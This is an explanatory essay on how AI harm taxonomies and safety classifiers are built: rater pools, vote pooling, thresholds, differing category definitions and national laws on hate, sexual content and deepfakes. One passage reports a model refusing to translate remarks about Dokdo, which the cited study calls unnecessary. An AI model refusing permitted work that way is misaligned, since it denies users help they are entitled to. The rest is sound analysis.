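# Whose norms AI harm taxonomies encode, and how disagreement about harm should shape them

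## How a list of harms becomes a classifier's verdict

A harm taxonomy is a list of defined categories of harmful content or conduct that developers use to train or test AI systems. Common categories include hate, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, violence and misinformation. AI companies and online platforms use these lists to build safety classifiers, which engineers also call guardrails. These are models that label a prompt, a response or an image as allowed or not allowed. A classifier may block a request before it reaches a chatbot, or block the chatbot's answer before it reaches the user.

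People disagree about what belongs in some of these categories, yet most classifiers return a single verdict per item, so someone decides whose view the verdict follows. Usually several people make that decision, in different departments and even different companies, and much of it looks like routine technical work. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), a study from Spotify, divides that work into operationalisation, which turns a policy's abstract aims into guidelines, training data and thresholds, and enforcement, which applies them to content. According to the study, policy experts traditionally wrote the guidelines and machine learning teams turned them into labelled data, often with limited collaboration.

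*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo, 2026) includes a comment about the Roman Catholic Church from a dataset of offensiveness ratings. The comment opens with "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Church will need to "wise up". It contains no slur or threat, and raters from different cultural backgrounds disagreed about its offensiveness.

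### The category and its written rule

Before anyone can label the comment, a policy team has to decide that hate is a category and write down what counts as a violation within it. The written rules for each category are the safety policy. OpenAI's current guide for developers, *Moderation*, defines hate as content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate" on the basis of race, religion, nationality, caste and several other attributes. Hateful content about groups outside the list, such as chess players, counts as harassment. The definition leaves open whether contempt for a church as an institution is hate based on religion.

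Other definitions could change the verdict on the comment. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier OpenAI classifier whose hate category covered insulting or derogatory content that targets a group or its members because of their group identity. Readers will disagree about whether the comment insults Catholics or bishops. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) puts hate speech and "offensive language" under the same heading, unethical acts, so the comment could violate that policy even if nobody thought it hateful.

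Teams sometimes explain why they define harm categories as they do. *AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), a training dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA, separates harassment from hate to fit "our organizational values" about which characteristics deserve protection. Other teams adopt existing definitions. *PL-Guard* (2025) uses the category definitions of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta, for its Polish dataset. Llama Guard also produced draft labels for the texts, which three human annotators then reviewed.

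### The instructions and the people who follow them

A rater, or "annotator" in many papers, is a person who labels content for training or evaluation. The developer's research or data staff write the instructions raters work from, which can leave more or less room for a rater's own opinion.

OpenAI wanted to leave raters little room for interpretation. Markov and colleagues found that imprecise instructions make raters rely on subjective judgement and produce inconsistent data. The company held regular calibration sessions on edge cases and on items where outside raters and its internal auditors disagreed. It then scored the raters' work against the auditors' labels, which it treated as the ground truth. On that measure, a rater who calls the Church comment hateful when the auditor does not has made a mistake. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) still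 refers readers to the 2022 paper for details of how the company labels data. According to *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), social media platforms also largely forbid frontline reviewers to use discretion, and write rules for them as black-and-white codes.

NVIDIA left more to its raters' judgment. It asked them to weigh tone, context and the speaker's intent, and to notice whether a text made them uncomfortable. Raters who could not decide were to choose "Needs Caution", which the instructions illustrated with "Off-course you want to hurt me!" Raters could easily choose that label for the Church comment too.

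The developer also chooses the raters, or at least writes the specification a contractor uses to recruit them. For the experiment in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the researchers asked an outside company for English-speaking raters in the United States aged 18 to 35. They supplied 50 screening questions with explanations, and the company kept the highest scorers. Such a test can weed out careless workers, but also people who read a borderline item differently from whoever wrote the answer key. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a stable core of 20 to 30 long-term annotators at a data service company, which drew them from several regions, trained them on the taxonomy and made them pass a qualifying exam.

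### From votes to one label

Each rater labels the item, and the developer combines their labels into a single pooled label, usually by majority vote. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) reports that each conversation normally gets only one rating, or three to five. NVIDIA's twelve annotators produced at least three labels for each item and agreed about 74% of the time.

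Suppose 100 raters from two groups label the Church comment, and that 20% of people in group A and 90% of people in group B call it unsafe. The developer can choose how many raters come from each group.

| Raters from A | Raters from B | "Unsafe" votes from A | "Unsafe" votes from B | Pooled share "unsafe" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 34% | safe |
| 50 | 50 | 10 | 45 | 55% | unsafe |

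Only the recruitment changed, while the definition, the comment and everyone's opinion of it stayed the same. If *b* is group B's share of the pool, the share of all raters who call the comment unsafe is 0.2 + 0.7*b*, which passes one half when group B supplies about 43% of the raters. With the small panels that projects use, the result also depends on chance. Three raters drawn at random from the first hundred would produce an "unsafe" majority about 27% of the time, and three from the second hundred about 58% of the time.

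The arithmetic doesn't show which pool is right. The 80/20 pool might match a platform's users exactly, and its majority could still outvote the people a comment is about. Recruiting widely is also not enough to give a developer a faithful picture of the public. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) points out that workers on crowdsourcing sites do not represent most populations of interest, and that majority voting always discards the ratings of people with less popular opinions.

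The real votes on the Church comment follow the same pattern as the invented ones. Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by where their countries fall on two scales of cultural values, and counted any rating above the lowest point on the offensiveness scale as a judgement of harm. None of the eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries called the comment harmful, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Across both groups, 38% of the raters called it harmful, so a majority rule labels it "safe".

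*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reports how often labels differ between groups of raters in a neighbouring task, in which people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The comparison includes only items on which each of two pools was unanimous, so no tie-breaking rule could affect the result. In one dataset, experts and crowdworkers still gave different labels on 23.6% of 2,885 items. In another, a benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited differed on 30.5% of 246 items. Some of these differences were between a preference and a tie; outright reversals came to about 9% in both datasets. These are preferences about quality, so the rates do not carry over to safety labels, but they do show that the effect in the table is not only theoretical.

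Changing the policy can change how content is labelled, just as changing the raters can. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a test set of 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu on hostility between men and women. When the policy changed, 10,000 of the posts received a different label, though their content was the same.

Majority voting needs additional rules, which matter most for borderline items. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) counted tied votes as unsafe when preparing NVIDIA's data for its own classifier. NVIDIA's team converted "Needs Caution" to safe in all its reported experiments, but noted that a more defensive product could convert it to unsafe. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two people labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, and a third person's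 view decided the label in nearly all the cases where they differed, most of which involved rudeness, intolerance or threats. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) used a stricter filter, dropping any item on which several language models reached no majority, which left fewer contested cases in the classifier's training data.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* that majority voting is still current practice. They object that it treats a rater's mistake, a vague rule and a real difference in values as the same thing.

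### From label to blocking

Machine learning engineers train the classifier on the pooled labels, usually without the vote counts. A comment that 51 of 100 raters called unsafe then gets the same label as one that all 100 called unsafe. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) kept this information in *Bielik Guard*. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 Polish texts, with an average of seven or eight ratings per text, and the classifier learned to predict the percentage of raters who had put a text in a category. For the invented pools above, the training targets would be 0.34 and 0.55. In testing, however, the team counted a text as a violation only if at least 60% of its raters did, so both invented pools would yield "safe".

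The engineers also choose the mix of safe and unsafe training examples. The Qwen Team had several of its own language models vote on how to label data, then checked the result against a small human-labelled set. It found that doubling the proportion of safe examples led the classifier to change some borderline items from unsafe to safe, even though the policy's definitions had not changed.

For a new item, the trained classifier returns a score for each category, generally between 0 and 1. OpenAI describes its scores as the model's confidence that the input contains content of that kind, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean worse content. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for developers who use its Gemini models, gives the example that "The robot punched me" might receive a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may think the second sentence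 is more severe. That service blocks content based on probability alone, while the default on Google's enterprise platform also uses severity, according to Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*.

The threshold is the score at which the system treats an item as a violation. If the Church comment scores 0.4 for hate, an application with a threshold of 0.3 stops it and one with a threshold of 0.5 lets it through. The company that supplies the classifier normally sets a default, and the developer of the application can often change it. Google lets developers choose a blocking level for each adjustable category and leaves these filters off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, though it always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children. Raising a threshold reduces false alarms but lets more violations through. The first version of Bielik Guard flagged too much text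 as crime, and Wróbel and colleagues attribute the second version's improvement entirely to recalibrating the crime threshold. For the smaller model, false alarms on real user prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but the share of violations it caught in a set of toxic prompts, nearly all about crime, also fell, from 70.2% to 55.7%.

Developers still have to decide what to do with flagged content. OpenAI advises them to use its scores to inform their own policies rather than to block content automatically. In an example from its guide, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence and is flagged. A children's app might remove the image, while a film archive might keep it. An application can also send the item to a human reviewer or act against the account that posted it. Refusal differs in that the chatbot itself declines the request. Labels affect refusals too, since, as Oesterling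 and colleagues note, developers use them as training data, as reward signals during training and as the standard in evaluations.

Some newer systems skip most of the labelling. A policy-conditioned classifier takes the written policy as an input, so the developer can change the rules without retraining the classifier. But Palla and colleagues write that teams often check whether the model applies the policy as intended by comparing its decisions with human labels or expert judgements. Teams that do this still have to choose the raters.

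### Harmful, illegal and blocked

Whether people judge the Church comment harmful, whether a law forbids it and whether a company blocks it are separate questions. Surveys and rating experiments provide evidence about people's judgements, statutes and court rulings about the law, and published policies and tests of released products about what companies do. The answers often differ. The taxonomy of Markov and colleagues classes erotic content as "undesired" even when it depicts nothing illegal. A separate subcategory covers sexual acts that could be illegal in real life, and according to a footnote, this mapped most closely to United States law. Chakrabarti and colleagues observe that a profit-seeking platform might also restrict whatever would antagonize its advertisers.

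For the same reason, raters' labels are easy to misread, and "unsafe" can mean different things in two datasets. A rater who applies a strict code reports whether a text breaks the company's rule, whatever the rater thinks of that rule. NVIDIA's raters, whose instructions mentioned discomfort, were partly reporting their own reactions. The volunteers for Bielik Guard came closer to giving an opinion, and Wróbel and colleagues accordingly treat safety as "social consensus rather than objective truth".

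### Three ways to handle the disagreement

A developer whose raters split over the Church comment has three broad options. It can model the disagreement by training the classifier to predict how different people or groups would judge an item. It can localize the policy so that the rules follow the law or norms of the country or community where the system operates. Or it can apply one standard, with the same rules for every user.

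## What published taxonomies contain and where their categories come from

Whichever of these options a developer chooses, someone must first write the list of categories. Many lists are public, so readers can compare their wording, see what they leave out and trace where the categories came from.

### Who writes the lists

MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops AI benchmarks, hopes its published list of hazards will become an international standard. Its AILuminate benchmark grades chatbots on 12 categories of hazardous content, including hate, sexual content, defamation, privacy and several kinds of crime. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) write in *AILuminate* that anyone could join the working group behind the benchmark, but that most participants were researchers and engineers. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Most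 of the other listed contributors worked for American or European companies and universities, though a few worked elsewhere, including at Makerere University in Uganda.

The group meant its list as "a baseline for all models in all regions", and version 1.0 treated every locale the same way. Version 1.1 added French but kept the same number of categories, according to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* In *Expanding AILuminate*, MLCommons acknowledges that today's benchmarks "were largely built for English-language, text-only interactions", and says it is researching multicultural versions.

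Researchers elsewhere have written their own lists. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a safety dataset in English and ten African languages because African contexts had not been a priority in existing taxonomies. They consulted two experts on AI ethics and governance in Africa and drew on two African works about AI policy, the usage policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the academic benchmark JailbreakBench. The paper lists the sources for each of its ten categories. Six have at least one African source, but only "Ethical & Moral Risk" is based entirely on African work. The hate category comes only from OpenAI, Anthropic and JailbreakBench.

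The Korean list has similar sources. *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tests models that handle both images and text, using 11 categories from a 2025 report whose lead author works at the Korean telecommunications company KT. That report draws on international regulations, OpenAI's documentation, an earlier MLCommons list and AIR 2024, a comparison of government and company rules.

Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*. They went line by line through eight government documents from the European Union, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine AI companies. They did not use language models for this, in case the models introduced errors.

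Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, took the opposite approach and used an automated agent to collect more than 150 policies on subjects such as social media, finance and law. With the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they then extracted over 1,000 rules and grouped them into more than 400 risk categories, so a language model helped define the categories. The sources they name in describing these subjects include Instagram, the American Bar Association, the UK judiciary and the EU's AI Act, and all are American, British, European or international bodies and laws.

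### Where hate and sexual content begin

AILuminate, AfriGuard and KSAFE-MM all have categories for hate and sexual content but define them differently. Only AfriGuard mentions misinformation in a definition.

| Taxonomy | Hate | Sexual content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILuminate | Demeaning or dehumanizing people because of "their sensitive, personal characteristics" | "Pornography" or "direct erotic chat" | No category |
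| AfriGuard | "Abusive, hateful, or discriminatory content", including insults | Content that is "exploitative, coercive, or inappropriate" | Part of political manipulation |
| KSAFE-MM | "Extreme negative sentiment" toward individuals, groups or ideologies, together with unjust treatment | "Inappropriate and harmful intentions in the sexual domain", including sexualized expressions | No category |

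Raters could judge the comment about the Catholic Church differently under each definition. AILuminate's definition concerns people, so a rater could reasonably decide that contempt for an institution falls outside it. AfriGuard's includes insults, and a rater who thinks the comment insults Catholics could call it a violation. KSAFE-MM's mentions ideologies, but it also requires unjust treatment, which is hard to find in the comment. A Korean rater might instead use a separate category, "Political and Religious Neutrality", which covers content that incites religious or political conflict.

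Taxonomies also differ within the United States. AILuminate's standard allows a chatbot to demean people for their profession, political affiliation or criminal history. A hateful joke about chess players would therefore be allowed under AILuminate, but OpenAI would count it as harassment. AILuminate also makes exceptions for fiction and education, so a chatbot may write a hateful character or explain a hateful ideology.

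The taxonomies also disagree about whether sexual content is harmful in every context. Ghosh and colleagues class it as a "contextual" hazard, which a developer can leave out of testing if the application calls for it. Their rules even allow a chatbot to encourage consensual sex, as long as it doesn't produce pornography or take part in erotic chat. Kim and colleagues put sexual content in the group they consider harmful "regardless of usage context". An adult fiction service could therefore switch the category off under Ghosh and colleagues' taxonomy, but not under Kim and colleagues'. AfriGuard's definition depends heavily on the word "inappropriate", so whoever applies it has to decide what counts.

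### False information has no settled place

The AILuminate categories closest to misinformation are defamation and specialized advice. Defamation covers only verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation. For specialized advice, which covers medical, legal, financial and electoral matters, raters check whether an answer carries a disclaimer and ignore whether it is true. An answer that gives the wrong polling day therefore passes if it warns that it may be inaccurate, while one that gives the right day fails if it has neither a disclaimer nor a link to an official source.

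Zeng and colleagues didn't use misinformation as a main heading either. They sorted what they found into four levels, and the closest of the 16 second-level headings are deception, manipulation and defamation. AfriGuard includes "coordinated misinformation" in its category for political and societal manipulation, which suggests that an organized campaign is a violation but leaves unclear whether one person's false rumour is.

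KSAFE-MM has no such category, although one of the failures that motivated it was a model's false claim linking North Korea to the May 18 Democratic Uprising, a pro-democracy revolt in South Korea in 1980. Kim and colleagues treat this as a culture-specific safety failure. It may not fall under any of AILuminate's 12 categories, because a false claim about the past can be made without giving advice, defaming a living person or demeaning anyone for a protected characteristic.

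### What governments and companies have in common

The bottom level of the AIR hierarchy has 314 risk categories, a number that depends partly on how Zeng and colleagues counted. For discrimination, they combined each discriminatory activity with each of 20 protected characteristics, which gave 60 categories. The same method gave another 72 for privacy. Together they make up 42% of the total. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) turned the hierarchy into a safety benchmark, so the counting method can affect what developers test.

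The third level, with 45 categories, is more useful for comparing governments. Zeng and colleagues state that the EU, the United States and China share seven of these, although the paper lists ten. Most of the ten concern privacy, discrimination, crime, business practices or automated decisions. The list includes neither hate speech nor sexual content.

This is weak evidence that the three jurisdictions disagree about hate or sexual content. The comparison covers rules on AI and data, and a government that already criminalizes hate speech has little reason to ban it again in an AI regulation. For the EU, the team read only the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, and most of the risks it found there appear in non-binding explanations. The American document was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

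Companies had more in common, at least in their headings. Zeng and colleagues grouped the 16 company policies into 13 sets. All 13 mentioned harassment, other crimes and two privacy categories, and 12 mentioned monetized sexual content. But the details varied. The team found 11 kinds of harassment across the policies, such as bullying, trolling and cursing, and no company listed more than six. Under "celebrating suffering", the Canadian company Cohere forbade belittling victims, and France's Mistral forbade denying major atrocities such as the Holocaust. DeepSeek and Baidu, both Chinese, forbade "beautifying" or "whitewashing" acts of war or aggression. A text could break one of these overlapping rules and comply with the others.

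Some companies wrote few rules of their own and relied on the law. Mistral had no specific rules on political manipulation, deception or other societal risks, only a broad ban on illegal content. Such a policy effectively changes with the law that applies to the user, even if the company didn't intend it to.

The influence of law on a company's list is easier to see in China. DeepSeek and Baidu were the only companies in the study that restricted offensive language or "disrupting social order", and Zeng and colleagues suggest they were adapting to local regulation. The two companies' policies covered more than 90% of the risk categories in China's main regulation on generative AI. A 2024 Chinese standard, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, adds a list of 31 risks that providers must mitigate, including "promotion of ethnic hatred" and "gender discrimination".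 An American reader would recognize both but might not expect other prohibitions in the Chinese documents, such as those on subverting state power or undermining national unity. Zeng and colleagues describe the pressure on companies to enforce these as censorship.

### New categories or new boundaries

Of the 21 categories in the African and Korean lists combined, about 16 have a close counterpart in AILuminate. The exceptions are AfriGuard's political manipulation, systemic risks and ethical risk, and KSAFE-MM's political and religious neutrality and anthropomorphism, which means an AI claiming to have emotions or consciousness. The local lists also omit some categories. AfriGuard, for example, has no heading for self-harm, though AILuminate and KSAFE-MM both have one.

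Kim and colleagues provide a direct test of how much is new by filling their categories with material from MM-SafetyBench, an English-language benchmark. They found enough existing items for nine of the 11 categories and had to write extra queries only for anthropomorphism and copyright, neither of which is specifically Korean.

The Korean team made a bigger change to the sorting principle. They group content by how the harm arises rather than by topic: content that is harmful in itself, content that becomes harmful through the way people use it, and content that violates laws or rights. This moved some boundaries. For instance, they split the older benchmark's single scenario for physical harm, putting direct attacks on people under violence and the making of weapons under weaponization.

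The clearest additions concern politics. AILuminate's only explicitly political rule is the one on electoral advice, while AfriGuard, KSAFE-MM and the Chinese rules all have broader political categories. AfriGuard's category is about deceiving the public, KSAFE-MM's is about provoking conflict between political or religious groups, and the Chinese rules protect the authority of the state. A speech that truthfully accuses a government of corruption might violate the Chinese rules but not AfriGuard's. Merging all three under a heading such as "political harm" would hide that disagreement.

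Even a narrower category can be contentious. One of AfriGuard's training examples is a request for a fiery speech in which opposition leaders in Togo accuse the United States of plotting a coup. The dataset labels the request unsafe, and the model answer is a refusal on the grounds that the allegations are unsubstantiated. Someone who thinks opposition politicians need wide freedom to make accusations could read the same category definition and decide that the request is safe.

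Local knowledge otherwise enters mainly through the examples. Azime and colleagues had Grok 3, a model from xAI, generate about 500 scenarios for each language or country group, and native speakers checked whether these were plausible and culturally authentic. One scenario is a fake United Nations appeal for refugees in the Congolese city of Goma, which would count as fraud under almost any taxonomy. For KSAFE-MM, Kim and colleagues found that only 8–10% of the items in the older benchmark had any cultural content, so they built a second set from 533 sensitive topics gathered from Korean online communities and a survey of social issues. These examples can reveal failures that a translated test would miss, but a developer could add them without changing the categories.

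### The same definition can give different verdicts

Published documents are good evidence of who wrote a taxonomy, how it is worded and what it leaves out, but much weaker evidence of how a rater or model will apply it, as the tests built on these taxonomies show.

KSAFE-MM used two language models as judges and counted an answer as harmful if either judge classified it that way. On the part of the benchmark that covers general risks, an average of 37.9% of the 12 tested models' answers counted as harmful. Requiring both judges to agree lowered the average to 19.2%, although the definitions of harm were the same and the ranking of the models stayed broadly similar.

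The language of the instructions also affected the judgements. One judge labelled the same answer, about using AI to manipulate photographs, unsafe when its instructions were in English and safe when they were in Korean. Kim and colleagues found that Korean instructions produced oversimplified judgements, so they used English instructions for their benchmark of Korean norms, while acknowledging that the judge would miss some nuances of the Korean text.

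A definition can also support opposite verdicts. A model refused a user's request to translate some remarks about Dokdo, islands that South Korea controls and Japan claims, because the translation might inflame the dispute. Kim and colleagues present this as an unnecessary refusal, but their political neutrality category covers content that incites political conflict, so a cautious reader could cite it to defend the refusal.

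In AfriGuard, all three raters agreed on whether a prompt was safe for 98.8% of prompts, on average across the ten languages. But the team had asked raters in languages with lower agreement to review their work, and Grok 3 had written the prompts to be either clearly benign or clearly harmful. High agreement on such prompts is little help in predicting how the same people would label the Church comment.

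Models had much more difficulty sorting AfriGuard's prompts into the ten categories, and they repeatedly did poorly on systemic and ethical risk. Azime and colleagues take this as support for consulting local experts. But overlapping definitions may also partly explain the results. Deception appears under both ethical risk and political manipulation, and raters had to choose whichever violation was most apparent.

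Kang and colleagues tested 19 classifiers on examples that language models had written to break or comply with the rules they had collected. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught between 55% and 60% of the violations of social media rules, but only 3.8% of those based on the EU's AI Act. An older version, Llama Guard 2, caught 53.4% of the AI Act violations, and OpenAI's text moderation service caught none. A classifier can only be expected to enforce the policy its developer trained it on, and a content filter may have no category for many of the things that the AI Act restricts, so these scores don't necessarily mean that the classifiers malfunctioned.

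## How laws draw the line on hate, sexual content and false information

A developer that blocks only what the law forbids, as Mistral did for political manipulation, still has to choose between competing definitions of harm, because laws differ by country. Denying the Holocaust is a crime in Germany and protected speech in the United States, and an insult to a religion that an American court would not punish can lead to prison in India or Singapore.

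### The international baseline

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, is the closest thing to a worldwide rule. Article 19 protects the freedom to express and receive ideas of all kinds, and governments may restrict it only if the restriction passes a three-part test. According to United Nations guidance quoted by the Carter Center, a restriction must be provided by law, pursue a legitimate aim (such as protecting public order or other people's rights), and be necessary and proportionate.

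The first requirement rules out vague prohibitions. A criminal law against "inappropriate" sexual content, the word AfriGuard uses, would probably fail because people couldn't tell in advance what it covered. The necessity requirement rules out a ban where a milder measure, such as an age check, would be enough. The legitimate aims leave more room for national differences, since Article 19 includes public morals among them. The Human Rights Committee, the panel of experts that monitors the treaty, wrote in 2011 that restrictions in the name of morals must not derive from only one tradition.

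Article 20 obliges governments to restrict some speech. They must prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred when it incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The treaty doesn't define these terms, so the UN human rights office held expert workshops in 2011 and 2012 to work out where the threshold should lie. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013) contains the result, a test with six factors:

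- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the speech
- how widely it spreads
- how likely it is to lead to action against the target group, and how soon

UN guidance quoted by the Carter Center treats speech as criminal incitement only if it meets all six of its criteria. The comment telling the Catholic Church to "wise up" would almost certainly not qualify, because it doesn't call for any action against Catholics.

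A safety classifier can't apply most of this test, because it usually receives only the text. It can assess content and form, but it has no information about whether the speaker is a general or a teenager, or whether a riot is under way nearby. The test is even harder to apply to a chatbot's answer, because the person who asked for it may never publish it, and its eventual audience is unknown when the classifier runs.

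The treaty also has less influence on national law than its membership suggests. When the United States ratified it in 1992, it rejected any duty under Article 20 that would conflict with its constitution. China signed but never ratified, and Singapore has not joined. In 2012 the United Nations Special Rapporteur on freedom of expression noted that the workshops had revealed "significant differences" in laws and court practice on incitement, between regions and within them. The treaty binds governments, not companies, so whether it could justify one standard for AI systems is a separate, ethical question.

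### Hate and insults to religion

American law sets the highest bar for punishing hateful speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had said at a rally that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. States may still punish threats and some other narrow kinds of speech, but the First Amendment has no general exception for hateful speech.

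A post claiming that the Nazis never built gas chambers is therefore lawful in the United States, unless it comes with something like a threat. Mocking a religion is also lawful. The Supreme Court held in 1952 that New York could not ban a film for being "sacrilegious".

In Germany the same post about gas chambers can bring up to five years in prison. Section 130 of the Criminal Code punishes incitement to hatred against national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, and its third paragraph covers publicly approving of, denying or playing down Nazi genocide in a way that could disturb the public peace. Germany's Constitutional Court ruled in 1994 that the constitution's protection of opinion does not cover Holocaust denial, which it treated as a demonstrably false statement of fact. In 2018 the court upheld a conviction for denial but overturned another for playing down Nazi crimes, because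 the lower courts had not shown that the speech threatened the peace.

Section 86a prohibits the symbols of banned organizations, including Nazi ones. The text reproduced by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, covers flags, badges, parts of uniforms, slogans and forms of greeting, and anything similar enough to be mistaken for them. The law makes exceptions for purposes such as art, research, teaching and news reporting. Using a swastika as a profile picture may therefore be a crime, even though showing the same image in a history lesson is lawful. An image classifier that only detects swastikas can't determine whether a particular use is legal, because that also depends on context.

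German law is narrower in other respects. According to papers for a bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, section 130's incitement offence applies only to speech that refers to part of the population inside Germany, which is one reason it doesn't normally cover denying Israel's right to exist. A separate offence, section 166, punishes abuse of a religion only if it could disturb the public peace, so prosecutors would struggle to apply it to the Church comment.

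Speech laws are harder to enforce across borders. The *German Criminal Code* extends to some incitement posted from abroad if people in Germany can see it and the person who posted it is German or makes a living there. German prosecutors may therefore be unable to charge an American who denies the Holocaust on an American website, even though they can charge a German who copies the post.

India has no specific law against Holocaust denial. Its new criminal code, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, took effect in July 2024 and kept the older offences of promoting enmity between groups (section 196) and insulting a religion (section 299). A prosecutor would need to show that the post about gas chambers stirred up hostility toward Jews or deliberately outraged their religious feelings. A crude attack on a prophet or a god fits section 299 more easily and can bring up to three years in prison. But the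 insult must be deliberate and malicious, a requirement the Indian Supreme Court relied on when it upheld the earlier version of the law in 1957. Angry criticism of the Church as an institution shouldn't qualify, although a complaint could still lead to a police investigation.

Singapore doesn't single out Holocaust denial either, but it gives officials more ways to intervene. Under the Maintenance of Religious Harmony Act, the government can prosecute people who incite hostility toward a religious group or insult its religion, and issue restraining orders against people who stir up religious ill will. In 2019, Parliament lowered the threshold for religious leaders because of their influence over followers, a consideration similar to the "speaker" factor in the Rabat test. It passed a similar law on race in 2025.

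American and Singaporean officials disagreed about the case of Amos Yee, a teenage blogger. In 2015 a Singapore court convicted him of intending to wound the religious feelings of Christians in a video that compared Jesus with Lee Kuan Yew, the country's first prime minister. Two years later a US immigration judge granted Yee asylum, finding that the prosecution was a pretext for silencing his political opinions.

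Human rights bodies don't agree about religious insults either. The Human Rights Committee considers laws against disrespect for a religion incompatible with the Covenant unless they cover only speech that meets the incitement threshold in Article 20. Yet in *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights upheld a €480 fine on a woman who had suggested in a seminar that Muhammad had paedophilic tendencies. A developer who wanted to base a hate category on human rights standards would have to choose between these positions.

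### Obscenity, drawings and deepfakes

American obscenity law explicitly allows norms to differ within one country. Marvin Miller had mailed brochures for adult books to people who hadn't asked for them, and in *Miller v. California* (1973) the Supreme Court used the case to define obscenity. Material is obscene only if all three of these conditions hold:

- the average person, applying "contemporary community standards", would find that the work as a whole appeals to a prurient interest in sex
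- it depicts sexual conduct, as state law defines it, in a patently offensive way
- it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value

The Court reasoned that people in Maine or Mississippi need not accept what people in Las Vegas or New York tolerate. It later ruled that local standards don't decide the third condition, so a novel doesn't count as worthless just because most residents of a town think it is.

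Community standards are hard to apply online, where a publisher may not know which community will see the material. One federal appeals court adopted a national standard for internet obscenity in 2009, and another rejected that standard the following year. In practice, most pornography featuring adults is lawful for adults in the United States, though in 2025 the Supreme Court let Texas require pornography sites to verify visitors' ages. AILuminate's ban on "direct erotic chat" therefore goes well beyond what American law requires for adults.

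Other countries ban pornography. Indonesia's 2008 pornography law prohibits making and distributing it. China punishes distribution of obscene material, with exceptions for medical works and works of artistic value, and India makes it a crime to publish sexually explicit material online. Germany, by contrast, allows adult pornography but makes it an offence to give minors access. A developer that switches off the sexual content category for an adult fiction service could comply with German law but break Indonesian law.

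Laws on sexual images of children largely agree when a real child was abused to make them, but diverge when no real child was involved. The US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on "virtual" child pornography in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), reasoning that such images record no crime and that making them creates no victims. Congress responded in 2003 with a law that covers drawings and cartoons but generally requires them to be obscene. In February 2025, a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge under that law for possessing AI-generated obscene images of children at home, relying on a 1969 ruling that protects private possession of obscene material. He left charges of producing and distributing the images in place, and prosecutors appealed the dismissal.

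England has criminalized possession of certain sexual drawings of children, even obviously fictional ones, since April 2010. When Japan banned possession of child pornography in 2014, it exempted manga and animation. A 2011 EU directive covers "realistic images" of children who don't exist. These rules rest on different theories of harm. One counts only harm to the child in the picture, while another also counts demand for such pictures or their effect on viewers. If a taxonomy has a single heading for child sexual abuse material, readers can't tell which theory it follows unless the definition says whether fictional images count.

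Laws on sexual deepfakes of real people have become more alike, but they still punish different acts. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish a realistic intimate image of someone without consent, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain already punished sharing them, and since early 2026 it has also been an offence there to create one or ask someone else to. South Korea went further in 2024 by criminalizing possession and viewing.

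American and English law also differ on which images are intimate. The American federal definition depends on exposed body parts or sexually explicit conduct. English law treats a person wearing only underwear as being in an intimate state. Sharing a realistic fake of a colleague in underwear could therefore be a crime in London but fall outside the federal law in New York.

### One chatbot under many laws

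These differences became visible when users of the social network X found they could use Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes users altering pictures of real people, including children, with simple text prompts in late 2025 and early 2026. Governments on several continents objected within weeks, but they used different laws and described the harm differently.

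Indonesia treated the images as pornography and blocked Grok on 10 January (Nangoy, 2026, *Indonesia becomes first country to block xAI tool Grok*). Officials also called the images a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Malaysia then blocked it too (Ng and Tarigan, *Malaysia and Indonesia become the first countries to block Musk’s chatbot Grok*). India's technology ministry, which had complained of "obscene" images even earlier, gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing about them.

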